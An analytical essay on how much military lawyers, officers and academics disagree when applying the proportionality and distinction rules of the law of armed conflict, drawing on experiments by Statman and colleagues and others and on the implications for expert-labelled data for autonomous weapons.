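# How Much Military Lawyers Disagree on Proportionality and Distinction Judgments

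## The two rules and the ways experts can disagree about them

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customary rules on how parties to a war may fight it. Two of its rules apply to almost every decision to attack. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

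Officers, lawyers and judges who apply the two rules to the same case do not always reach the same answer. Their disagreement has long mattered to commanders and courts, and it now matters to engineers because states are developing autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Anyone who trains or certifies such a weapon needs cases paired with answers, and expert judgment is the obvious source. How well experts can supply those answers depends a good deal on what they disagree about.

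### The treaty text

The usual wording of both rules comes from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States never ratified it, but *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, an essay on proportionality from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes the proportionality provisions as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

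Under Article 48, the parties must "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 51, civilians may not be "the object of attack", a protection they have "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

Article 52 defines a military objective by two conditions, and an object must meet both. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralization must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can therefore be a military objective while an armoured column needs it and lose that status once the front has moved on.

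Attackers are often unsure what they are looking at. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires them to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. It does not state how much doubt is enough to trigger these presumptions. The United States adopted similar language in 2023, when *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced text on a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Lieber Institute's commentary on the changes, *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, adds that in its writer's view the attacker must consider all relevant information that is reasonably available.

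Proportionality appears twice in the Protocol. Article 51 lists disproportionate attacks among the indiscriminate ones. Article 57 applies the rule to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. Proportionality applies only if the target is lawful under the distinction rule, so no military advantage makes it lawful to aim at civilians.

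### Expectation, not outcome

The words "expected" and "anticipated" are central to the proportionality rule because they make it depend on what the attacker reasonably believed beforehand. An attacker who reasonably expected two civilian deaths has not broken the rule if forty people turn out to have been sheltering unseen in the cellar. But launching an attack expected to kill forty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode. The Lieber Institute essay explains that results matter only as evidence of what the people who planned, approved and carried out the attack believed, or should have believed.

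Lawyers measure that belief against what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In the passage that the essay quotes, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", using the available information sensibly, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test takes into account the information the attacker actually had and the pressure of the moment, but it holds the attacker's reasoning to an outside standard. The attacker's circumstances can weigh heavily. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, recalls that a Nuremberg tribunal cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic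 over his scorched-earth tactics because, from his position, he could have concluded that circumstances permitted them.

A criminal conviction requires more than a disproportionate attack. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, the attacker must have known that the attack would cause the harm, and the harm must be "clearly excessive". A court can therefore acquit a commander whose attack was unlawful, so an acquittal is weak evidence about whether the attack was proportionate.

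Under a standard of this sort, the verdict also depends on information that outsiders seldom see. Townley quotes the lawyer William Fenrick, who predicted in 2007 that participants with a deep knowledge of the facts and the technology would develop one version of the law, and external reviewers without that knowledge would develop another. Townley thinks this is coming true. He does not assume that the insiders have better facts, and he cites criticism of US investigators for rarely interviewing witnesses of air strikes.

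### Why "excessive" has no number

Neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute sets a numerical test for proportionality. Henderson and Reece observe in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law* that the treaties leave the key terms undefined and that courts have done little to explain them. According to the Lieber Institute essay, an attack that kills six combatants and seven civilians is not unlawful merely because more civilians than combatants died. Killing the commander of a major enemy unit might justify considerable civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might not justify any civilian deaths. The essay takes its definition of "excessive" from a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, where the term means a "significant imbalance" between the advantage and the harm. This definition rules out simply comparing death counts, but "significant" is also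 unquantified.

The drafters probably could not have done otherwise, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying the same object changes from day to day. Legal theorists would call proportionality a standard, like a duty to drive with reasonable care, and not a rule, like a speed limit. Two police officers with working radar guns will agree about who broke a speed limit, but they may well disagree about who drove without reasonable care. Townley argues that the law of targeting has always mixed rules and standards, that the Yugoslavia tribunal moved it towards standards, and that the public now pushes it towards rules because people want to judge attacks quickly from their visible effects.

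If "excessive" is a standard, a single case may have more than one acceptable answer. Israel's Supreme Court accepted this when applying the law of occupation, describing a "zone of proportionality" within which any choice the authorities make is lawful. The Lieber Institute essay that reports the ruling warns against carrying proportionality from one branch of law into another, and the court's tests for occupation are different. Still, the reasonable commander standard probably leaves a similar zone, where two commanders can give opposite orders and both be reasonable.

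### Who decides and who advises

Several people usually work on a planned strike. An intelligence analyst identifies the target and reports who else is nearby. A weapons specialist picks the munition, fuse and angle of attack and predicts the damage. A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the United States, advises on whether the strike would be lawful. The commander then decides whether to carry it out.

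*The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025), a primer by four retired senior judges and officials, summarizes the American rule for military lawyers, commonly called JAGs, as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". The commander is responsible for the decision whatever the lawyer advised. The lawyer is supposed to separate what the law requires from what is merely prudent. About 5,000 military lawyers serve on active duty. Their work also includes courts-martial, contracts, wills and landlord disputes, so a sample of military lawyers is not necessarily a sample of targeting experts.

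When a record shows that a lawyer had "no legal objection" to a strike, the lawyer may have judged the harm proportionate, or may only have found that a lawful case for the strike could be made. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* illustrates the pressure to give that answer with an invented scene, which Cohen based on his own observations as an Army captain and another officer's published account. A commander wakes a lawyer in the night, points to a man on a drone feed and asks whether he can kill him. The lawyer thinks the man is probably too close to a building. But more than a hundred people have worked for months to find him, everyone in the room is waiting to hear "no legal objection", and the commander will later write the lawyer's performance evaluation. The scene does not show how often lawyers give way. Cohen argues that the Army should take commanders out of these evaluations.

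The position of American military lawyers has also changed since early 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. (Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* mentions only the Army and Air Force.) About 600 military lawyers have since worked as immigration judges and federal prosecutors, according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). In July 2026 the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs announced that he would retire nearly a year early for personal reasons (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). From September the Air Force no longer treated 55 years of its top lawyers' opinions as binding, though these dealt largely with matters such as promotions, discharges and records requests,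 according to *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026).

Military lawyers keep their role in targeting on paper, though practice may differ. Hegseth's memorandum of March 2026, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions to Enhance Legal Support*, leaves the law of armed conflict with judge advocates and tells the services to preserve their statutory independence. But Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, said in Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) that serving colleagues tell him nobody seeks their input on the legal opinions behind the Iran war and the boat strikes. Lepper is a critic, and his account is second-hand. The officers Hegseth fired did not advise on individual strikes; as Baker and colleagues explain, their posts concern recruiting, training and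 advice to the service secretaries. Any effect on targeting judgments would probably be indirect and slow to appear.

### One strike, four disagreements

Suppose an enemy brigade runs its operations from the cellar of a disused printing works, twelve metres from a block of flats. The brigade will attack at dawn, and losing its command post would probably delay the attack by a day. A planner proposes dropping a single guided bomb tonight and expects it to kill eight residents of the flats. Four advisers disagree with one another's conclusions, and each pair could be disagreeing about something different.

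They may disagree about the facts. One analyst thinks the staff moved out last night and left their aerials behind as a decoy, while another thinks they are still in the cellar. If the staff have gone, the building may no longer be a military objective, in which case the attack fails on distinction and the question of proportionality doesn't arise. Another drone pass tonight might settle the disagreement, or a captured officer might settle it next month.

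Experts may agree on every fact and still disagree about the forecast of harm. One weapons specialist might predict three deaths because the cellar will contain the blast, while another predicts fifteen because the old masonry next door will collapse. Armed forces use collateral damage estimation, a formal procedure for forecasting civilian harm from a planned strike, partly to narrow such gaps. A single strike cannot show who was right, since eight deaths are compatible with both forecasts if each was an average. Comparing recorded forecasts with outcomes over a hundred strikes could show whose forecasts tend to be too low. Military advantage is also a forecast, and it is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike.

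The dispute may instead be about what the law means. Two of the eight residents are civilian technicians who repair the brigade's radios by day. Lawyers may disagree about whether this work counts as taking a direct part in hostilities and, if it does, whether the technicians are still taking part while asleep. A lawyer who answers yes to both leaves them out of the count. Or the real purpose of the strike may be to make the enemy send its reserves to the wrong sector. Under the Lieber Institute essay's approach, that gain would count because the advantage comes from the attack as a whole, while the residents' fear and inconvenience would not count as harm. Camera footage cannot resolve questions like these, some of which have split expert groups, but a court can, and a government can do so for its own forces by writing its position into a manual.

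Two commanders can disagree even when none of those differences remain. Both accept that the command post is in the cellar, that eight people will die, that all eight count and that the gain is one day. One calls the harm excessive and the other orders the strike. If they argue about how many soldiers the extra day would save, they are disagreeing about a forecast again. Once they agree on those numbers too, they can still disagree about how much harm the advantage justifies, and the treaty's only standard for that is the word "excessive".

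Some tests can catch absurd or inconsistent judgments of this last kind. Hardly anyone would accept a hundred dead residents for one sentry, and a person who accepts ten deaths for a small gain but refuses five for a larger one would need to explain why. But these tests do not show whether eight deaths for one day is the right limit.

The four kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse because a verdict of "lawful" or "unlawful" does not show why advisers disagree. Matching verdicts can also hide a disagreement. Two advisers may both approve the strike, one because she believes the flats are empty and the other because he thinks eight deaths would be acceptable. They would disagree if a light in a window suggested that someone was home.

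This matters to anyone who wants expert labels, which are experts' judgments on cases, recorded as the answers that a system should learn or be scored against. Ground truth is the set of answers that the developer or tester treats as correct. A biopsy may show that a radiologist's label of "tumour" was wrong. Later evidence can, in principle, also correct labels about who was in the cellar or how many people a given bomb kills. A label that depends on a reading of the law is correct only relative to that reading, so whoever records the label needs to record the reading too.

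No test can confirm that an expert has weighed civilian harm against military advantage correctly, as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Asking more experts helps with a forecast because individual errors tend to cancel, at least if the experts do not all share the same bias. When experts weigh harm against advantage, a larger panel gives a steadier estimate of what people like its members think, but a panel from another army or profession might settle just as steadily on a different answer.

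## The experiment that asked experts how many civilian deaths are acceptable

There is no standard answer for how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies, but researchers can measure how much experts disagree by asking them about the same attack. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Unreliable protection* with academics, military officers and members of the public. They believed they were the first to test experimentally whether experts can apply the proportionality rule. An earlier Hebrew report on the same experiment, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), gives the design and detailed figures. The experiment had no separate sample of serving military lawyers.

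### The two attacks

The 289 academics came from 11 countries and had published on the law or ethics of war. Nearly half worked in philosophy and nearly half in law (they could name more than one field), and about 70% said they were qualified to join an official inquiry. The 234 officers served in the American and Israeli forces, though an appendix table lists 243, possibly in error. They had served for 17 years on average, and 62% had combat experience. The 960 members of the public were US residents who resembled the national population in most respects. Comparing them with the other two groups gives some idea of how expertise affects people's judgments.

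Everyone read about two attacks in a war between two unnamed countries. Country B has invaded Country A without justification and wants to annex a large part of it. After two weeks and serious losses on both sides, A has slowed the invasion but has not driven B out. In one scenario, A can bomb the headquarters of B's general staff. This would have considerable strategic value because it would damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A wants to bomb a fairly small air base, one of B's three, to reduce B's capacity for air strikes in the area.

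Both targets are next to densely populated districts, and the chance to strike will probably be gone tomorrow. Respondents also read that nobody could predict exactly how much either attack would help A win or how many lives it would save on A's side. The researchers stipulated that A could not gain the same advantage in a less harmful way, because people often confuse the question of whether a less harmful option exists with proportionality.

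Respondents first said whether the headquarters or base was a legitimate military target, leaving civilian harm aside. Only those who said yes were then asked about civilian deaths. They could permit the attack only if it put no civilian lives at risk, permit it with almost any number of civilian deaths, permit it up to a number of deaths that they wrote in, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

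The researchers also randomly varied three details that should not affect the answer: which target came first, whether the attack was in the past or the future, and whether the text mentioned 30 civilian deaths. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, because people's own estimates tend to move towards it. The text about past attacks always mentioned the 30 deaths, so there were three versions in two orders, or six groups. Respondents who saw the anchor said whether the attack was permissible at 30 deaths before giving their own limit.

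### The limits they gave

The table covers only the respondents who wrote in a number. The middle half of their answers lies between the lower and upper quartiles, and the interquartile range is the upper quartile minus the lower. The values in the last two columns come from dividing values in the other columns.

| Target | Group | Gave a number | Median limit | Lower and upper quartile | Interquartile range ÷ median | Upper ÷ lower quartile |
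|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 125 | 50 to 500 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 50 | 30 to 200 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Headquarters | Public | 196 | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Air base | Academics | 69 | 50 | 15 to 100 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Air base | Officers | 99 | 50 | 20 to 100 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Air base | Public | 160 | 40 | 12 to 100 | 2.2 | 8.3 |

Of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters, a quarter set the limit at 50 civilian deaths or fewer, and another quarter set it at 500 or more. The averages are much higher than the medians and nearly useless. The officers' average for the air base is 30,888 deaths, and the published standard deviation is consistent with one officer having answered about three million.

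Fewer than a quarter of all participants gave a number for the air base, and only slightly more did so for the headquarters. Among the academics, 66 out of 289 gave a maximum number of deaths for the headquarters. Some of the others had rejected the target and never saw the question, and some accepted either no deaths or almost any number. Giving a number was the most common choice among academics, ahead of either extreme, so these groups cannot account for everyone, and more than sixty academics apparently said that they could not give a reasoned answer or did not answer.

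This selection could bias the measured spread in either direction. The quartiles leave out everyone who would accept no civilian deaths or almost any number of them, and including these opposite extremes would widen the spread. The academics who declined to answer might have converged if they had known more, or scattered just as widely. Either way, the figure of 125 describes fewer than one in four of the academics and should not stand for what experts in general consider acceptable.

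### How much spread is too much?

People become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow, which psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law. For example, the step from 10 deaths to 20 feels larger than the step from 510 to 520. A group that favours higher limits will therefore tend to give answers that are more spread out in absolute terms. Statman and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the interquartile range of each group's answers by the median. As a practical threshold, they counted a group as relatively reliable if the result was no more than 1.

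Suppose the upper quartile is *k* times the median and the lower quartile is the median divided by *k*. The researchers' ratio is then *k* − 1/*k*, which reaches the threshold of 1 when *k* is about 1.62. The upper quartile is then about 2.6 times the lower one, so a group whose middle half of answers ranged from 50 to 130 deaths would just about pass. In the actual answers, the upper quartile was between five and ten times the lower.

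The researchers applied the test to American academics, other academics, American officers and Israeli officers, and none of the four groups passed for either target. The academics from outside the United States came closest, scoring 1.15 for the headquarters, where their middle half spanned 115 deaths around a median of about 100. American officers did worst on the same target, scoring 5.43, with a middle half that spanned more than 900 deaths around a median of roughly 175.

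The threshold is a convention, and one of these results depends on it. With a threshold of 1.2, the non-American academics would have passed on the headquarters. The American officers would have failed under almost any plausible threshold. The ratio is also distorted when answers bunch towards one side. For the headquarters, academics and the public both had an upper quartile ten times the lower one, yet the academics' ratio is nearly double the public's because their median lies closer to the bottom of the range.

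Nationality explained far more of the disagreement than profession. The researchers found no real difference between academics from different fields, or between officers with and without combat experience, but they had so few numerical answers that they could easily have missed a modest one. Americans in both expert groups gave higher limits than the others and agreed less with one another. For the headquarters, the middle half of the Israeli officers' answers spanned only 83 deaths.

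The difference in limits also appeared when the researchers used a Cox model, which medical statisticians normally use to study how long patients survive. Here the number of deaths replaces time, and the model estimates how likely respondents are to stop at a given number if they accepted every lower one. American officers were about a quarter as likely as Israeli officers to stop at any given number, and American academics were 0.4 times as likely as other academics. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps of this size.

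In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article for general readers, Statman says that Israeli officers are far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their international counterparts. The experiment compared them only with Americans. It also concerned an imaginary invasion by a neighbouring state, so it provides no evidence about how either army behaves in the wars it fights. It does show that officers from two allied armies that teach the same rule can apply it differently.

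### Where the experts did better

Experts disagreed much less on the distinction question. Among officers, 97.4% accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target and 94.9% accepted the air base. The academics' figures were 91.1% and 89.3%, and the public's were 73.9% and 69.9%. A general staff headquarters and a working air base are about as clear as military objectives get, so we can infer little from these figures about harder cases, such as a power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital. Even so, roughly one academic in ten rejected each target. Some may have taken the neighbouring civilians into account, though the question was meant to exclude them, or may have read "legitimate" in a moral sense.

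The experts also understood the structure of the proportionality rule. A legitimate target of real military value should justify some risk to civilians, but not unlimited risk, so someone who knows the rule should answer neither zero deaths nor almost any number. Most academics and officers chose a limit in between, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three answers.

The researchers then checked whether people accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. They divided each respondent's limit for the headquarters by their limit for the air base and averaged the results. The average was reliably above 1 for academics and officers but not for the public. Judging by the counts in the appendix, only 53 academics and 75 officers gave both limits, which the comparison requires. In the table, the difference among officers appears in the quartiles, which rise from 20 and 100 for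 the air base to 30 and 200 for the headquarters, but not in the median, which is 50 for both.

The evidence on bias is weaker than the summary in the Hebrew report suggests. According to the report, the three irrelevant details swayed academics and the public but not officers. In the appendix, however, the anchor has no statistically significant effect on any group. Only two effects are marked as significant, both only at the loose 10% level. Academics gave higher limits when they saw the headquarters first, and the public gave higher limits for attacks in the past.

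For the officers, the estimated effects are close to zero but imprecise. For the anchor, a 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from about half to nearly double the chance of stopping at a given number. That range includes the estimate for academics, so officers may be just as easy to anchor, but the experiment was too small to tell.

### From disagreement to unreliability

Statman and colleagues argue that experts' judgments cannot be reliable without reasonable agreement, because experts who cannot agree cannot be credited with knowledge of the matter. Agreement does not guarantee reliability, since experts can all make the same mistake. The researchers conclude that civilians cannot count on the proportionality rule to protect them, even when armies try to obey it, and that experts are less trustworthy as judges of past attacks.

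The argument works well if every attack has one correct limit. If the limit for the headquarters is 100 deaths, the academics who said 50 and those who said 500 were all wrong. But if the law allows commanders a range of reasonable choices, people who gave different answers could all have applied it correctly, and their disagreement would be poor evidence of ignorance. The safety of people living beside the headquarters would still depend heavily on which law-abiding commander they faced. And if the lawful range ran from 50 deaths to 500, the rule would restrain very few attacks on targets of this kind.

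Respondents may also have disagreed because they made different estimates of the military advantage. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who comments on the results in the Hebrew report, suggests this as one of three sources of disagreement, along with the vagueness of the rule and opposing moral intuitions about killing bystanders. The scenario leaves enough room for interpretation that two people who would both accept one civilian death for every two lives saved could give very different answers. One might assume that bombing the general staff would shorten the war and save a thousand lives, and so write 500. Another might expect the deputies to take over by evening, put the saving at a hundred lives, and write 50. Those two answers are the academics' two quartiles.

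The experiment's design does not separate these explanations. The researchers could have fixed the military advantage, for instance by stating that the attack would save 200 soldiers, and then measured how much of the spread remained. They chose to keep the uncertainty that real commanders face. This makes the scenario more realistic, but it also means the spread combines disagreement about forecasts with disagreement about values, in unknown proportions.

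Reliability can also mean that the same person gives the same answer twice. Each respondent judged each target only once, so the experiment cannot show whether an officer who wrote 50 would have written 200 a few days later. An officer who consistently gives low limits has a view that others can discover and argue with. But if the answers are largely noise, averaging several answers from the same officer would reduce it, and a large gap between two officers might mean little.

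Finally, commanders rarely have to state a maximum. They receive a forecast of civilian deaths and approve or refuse the strike. An officer with a limit of 50 and one with a limit of 500 would give the same order whenever the forecast was below 50 or above 500. How often they disagreed would depend on how many strikes had forecasts between those numbers. In a reply printed with the Hebrew report, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan write that most attacks fall between the extremes on which experts agree, but they give no figures on actual strikes to support this. For targets less valuable than a general staff, the limits would presumably be lower and the disagreements would involve fewer deaths.

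### The argument over surveys

Lawyers had already argued in 2015 about whether a survey can test proportionality at all. They were responding to an online survey by Janina Dill, then a lecturer at Oxford, who wanted to know how people without military expertise judge civilian deaths in war. Her questions named a target and a number of civilians killed, and asked whether the attack was proportionate. One reader noticed that she had people judge attacks from both the Israeli and Hamas sides, apparently to see whether their answers depended on whose cause they thought just.

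In Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*, the law professors Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen objected to the whole exercise. A commander would know how the target fitted into the wider operation, when civilians usually moved through the area, which weapons were available, whether friendly troops were in contact with the enemy and whether another chance to strike would come. Dill's respondents knew almost none of this. The only reasonable answer, they wrote, was "I need more information". They also complained that respondents were judging the results of attacks, although the legal test is what the attacker expected, and that a survey of the public replaced the reasonable commander's judgment with popular opinion.

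Dill replied in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that she had deliberately left out the context. After a commander has considered every detail about weapons and enemy positions, someone still has to decide how many lives the advantage is worth. Dill wanted to measure that final judgment, and a more detailed scenario would have partly measured how people interpret the details. She argued that the judgment draws on basic moral commitments rather than technical military knowledge, and that in some armed forces civilian politicians make it. She asked about results because they are what civilians see and suffer. She was also interviewing military practitioners for the same project, partly to find out whether they agreed with one another.

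Dill is right that respondents must still weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, however much context they are given. But when a question leaves context out, respondents fill it in themselves. An artillery officer who reads "air base" may picture the last one he saw, with its fuel stores and forty aircraft, while a philosopher may picture a runway and a hut. A scenario with little detail isolates the moral judgment only if respondents fill in the gaps in roughly the same way. More detail would fill some of these gaps but also add new things to interpret, so its effect on the spread of answers is hard to predict without testing it.

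Kevin Jon Heller, who had completed Dill's survey, responded to the critics in *So How Do We Assess Proportionality?* (Opinio Juris, 2015). He accepted much of the warning about hindsight and did not think Dill's questions captured the complexity of a commander's task. But he asked what the critics would use instead of outside judgment. The assessment depends largely on what the commander was thinking, and a commander facing prosecution may lie about that or unconsciously misremember it. Investigators and judges therefore have to draw inferences from imperfect evidence, including the consequences of the attack. If outsiders must make these judgments anyway, it is useful to know how much the judgments vary.

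The later experiment by Statman and colleagues avoids several of the 2015 objections. It included officers, and many respondents judged an attack that had not yet happened. A reader of Heller's post had pointed out that Dill's survey forced people to answer yes or no, which could make uncertain respondents look certain. Dill had replied that people who did not know could leave the survey unfinished. Statman's respondents could say that they had no reasoned answer. Few academics gave a limit, which suggests that many of them chose this option.

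The complaint about thin scenarios still applies. A few paragraphs about a headquarters are more than Dill's respondents had, but they include no intelligence reports, blast estimates or maps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts diverge widely when they must fill in the details of a short description themselves. It is weaker evidence about a targeting team that has worked on the same file for a week. If such a team does agree, it may be for poor reasons, since its members share a commander and hear one another's opinions before giving their own.

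### Sharper rules or better procedures

If the disagreement is real, one response is to make the rule less vague. Kremnitzer proposes that commanders describe the expected advantage as concretely as possible and, where they can, in lives saved, so that both sides of the comparison have the same unit. Kremnitzer also proposes that they ask how many of their own civilians they would accept losing if the enemy gained a similar advantage from an attack on them. A related idea is that attackers should treat all civilians as if they were their own citizens. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* accepts that this idea has some value but argues that it is not enough and can mislead.

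Kremnitzer would also permit an attack only if its realistic advantage significantly outweighed the harm to civilians. This test would be stricter than the treaty's but probably not much clearer, since "significantly" is not quantified either. His suggestion of mock trials is more promising. Courts have decided too few proportionality cases to provide guidance, so he wants experienced commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges to work through invented ones. Over time, their decisions could serve as shared reference points. People who learned from them might well agree more often, though partly because they had the same training.

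Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor who also comments in the Hebrew report, rejects the assumption that proportionality is supposed to produce a number. In his account, the drafters made "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to take care. He writes that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone over proportionality, the defendant had also failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone.

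Cohen would therefore judge the process. A commander must gather the information about nearby civilians that a reasonable commander would, and must plan the attack to avoid or minimize harm to them. The force must warn civilians unless a warning would defeat the operation. As far as time allows, the person who knows most about the likely effects should decide. Whenever civilians are harmed, the force must investigate independently, and if it departed from its orders or from these duties, the investigation must be transparent and prompt.

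Outsiders can check many of these duties without settling how much a life is worth. For example, an investigator can find out whether anyone watched the building overnight or considered a smaller bomb. Cohen develops the approach in a 2021 book with David Zlotogorski, which uses Statman's results as part of the evidence that lawyers disagree about almost every aspect of proportionality. According to Zwanenburg's (2022) review, they argue that procedures create a "zone of reasonableness", make clear who is accountable for a decision and bring in a wider range of opinions.

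The approach leaves a gap because a commander could collect excellent intelligence, issue a warning, choose the smallest suitable bomb and still order an attack that kills two hundred people for a minor gain. Precautions do not replace the separate ban on excessive harm. Under Cohen's list, someone still has to make the decision, and that person faces the same question as the respondents in the experiment.

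Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also want to keep the rule. In their reply, they argue that experts can still recognise grossly excessive attacks, and that the drafters may have meant only such attacks by "excessive". For less extreme cases, they suggest that states might hold back when in doubt, unless the war threatens their existence. They think courts should rarely convict soldiers for disproportionate attacks, and they place more hope in the separate duty to cause no more harm than the attack requires. They concede that nobody has shown that armies apply that duty reliably, and call for a similar experiment to test this.

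*In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), published two years after the journal article, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which is concerned with good character more than with rules or results. This approach focuses on the person choosing the number rather than the number itself, much as Cohen focuses on the procedure. It may be a fairer way to judge a commander afterwards, but it offers less help beforehand, because two conscientious people can still choose very different limits.

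Zwanenburg considers procedures valuable, partly because they spare soldiers in the field from mastering the legal debates. But he thinks Cohen and Zlotogorski give up too quickly on clarifying the rule itself. States might agree on more than they do now, even if they may never agree on everything. Whoever drafts a procedure also has to take a position on what the rule means. For example, an army that wants its riskiest strikes to go to a more senior officer must first decide how many expected deaths make a strike risky.

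## Experiments on what moves experts' judgments

Two experts may disagree about whether a strike was lawful because they put different values on civilian lives and military success. They may also disagree because one of them has heard that the bomb hit a school bus nobody had expected, although only what the attacker could have foreseen matters legally. An armed force can prevent this second kind of disagreement by not telling its reviewers about the bus, but when reviewers differ in their values, it can only choose whose values to apply.

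Researchers usually vary a detail of a strike at random between groups of experts, because an expert asked to judge the same strike twice would remember the first answer. Statman and colleagues did this to look for anchoring and order effects. Large random groups hold much the same mix of values, so if their average verdicts differ, the detail must have changed some people's answers. Such a change is a fault only if the detail is legally irrelevant.

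### Targeted killings and political views

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, tested how much lawyers' proportionality judgments depend on the facts and how much on politics. In June and July 2013 they surveyed 331 Israeli lawyers. Half were master's students in law at five universities. The other half worked in the public and private sectors and were invited through 25 of the researchers' contacts. The researchers did not select for targeting experience.

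Each lawyer read one of 16 versions of a plan to kill two members of Islamic Jihad from the air. The versions combined four purposes with four levels of risk. In the weakest purpose, the two men had helped fire rockets two days earlier, injuring two civilians in the town of Sderot. In the next, they were going to help fire rockets within 24 hours, and a similar attack two weeks before had injured two civilians. The third purpose changed those injuries to three deaths, and the fourth made the men commanders.

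In the riskiest version, the men were in a car in Gaza City, with many bystanders nearby and possibly other passengers inside. The researchers then added that Israel could not capture the men, moved the car to an unpopulated area, and finally replaced it with a motorcycle, which could not hide a passenger.

| Change to the plan | Change in probability of a "proportionate" verdict (percentage points) | p-value |
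|---|---|---|
| Punishing a past attack → preventing a coming one | +20.0 | 0.012 |
| Earlier attack injured two → killed three | −1.2 | 0.986 |
| Ordinary members → commanders | +7.6 | 0.302 |
| Capture not mentioned → capture impossible | +13.6 | 0.10 |
| Car in the city → car outside it | +23.7 | 0.002 |
| Car → motorcycle | +1.9 | 0.476 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. The lawyers clearly distinguished prevention from punishment and a crowded street from an empty one. More surprisingly, they did not react to the number of people the rockets might kill, even though saving lives is a large part of the advantage. The researchers suspect that their wording caused this, because readers who know how randomly rockets land may not have expected the next attack to resemble the last.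 The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since only about 83 lawyers read each version of the purpose.

Political views made a bigger difference than any of these facts. The lawyers placed themselves on a five-point scale from extreme right to extreme left, which in Israel mostly separates hawks from doves on the Arab-Israeli conflict. With all other variables held at their averages, the probability of a "proportionate" verdict was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for the centre and 52.1% for doves. The gap of nearly 39 points between hawks and doves about equals the combined effect of ruling out capture, leaving the city and switching to a motorcycle.

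Politics still explains only part of the disagreement. If those percentages are the chances that a randomly chosen lawyer approves an average plan, a hawk and a dove would disagree about 48% of the time, two doves about 50%, and two hawks only 17%. A panel of only doves would therefore agree no more often than a mixed one.

Hawks and doves also responded to the facts in much the same way, although their baseline judgments seem to have differed. The researchers found no sign that hawks gave more weight to the purpose of the strike, or doves to the danger for bystanders, though the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest difference. These results suggest that such lawyers might agree on which of two plans is worse while disagreeing on whether either is lawful. The experiment cannot confirm this for individuals, because each lawyer saw only one plan.

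Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues call political preferences "legally irrelevant". This is right if a lawyer approves a plan just because it is the army's. It is less obviously right if hawks and doves differ over how much risk to civilians is acceptable to prevent a day of rocket fire, because anyone applying the word "excessive" has to make that judgment. Hawks and doves may also make different predictions, such as whether killing two men would stop a rocket attack or provoke another. Researchers cannot assign political views at random, so the gap could partly reflect something correlated with those views, such as military service. The gap is evidence that experts differ from one another, not that any one expert would waver between answers.

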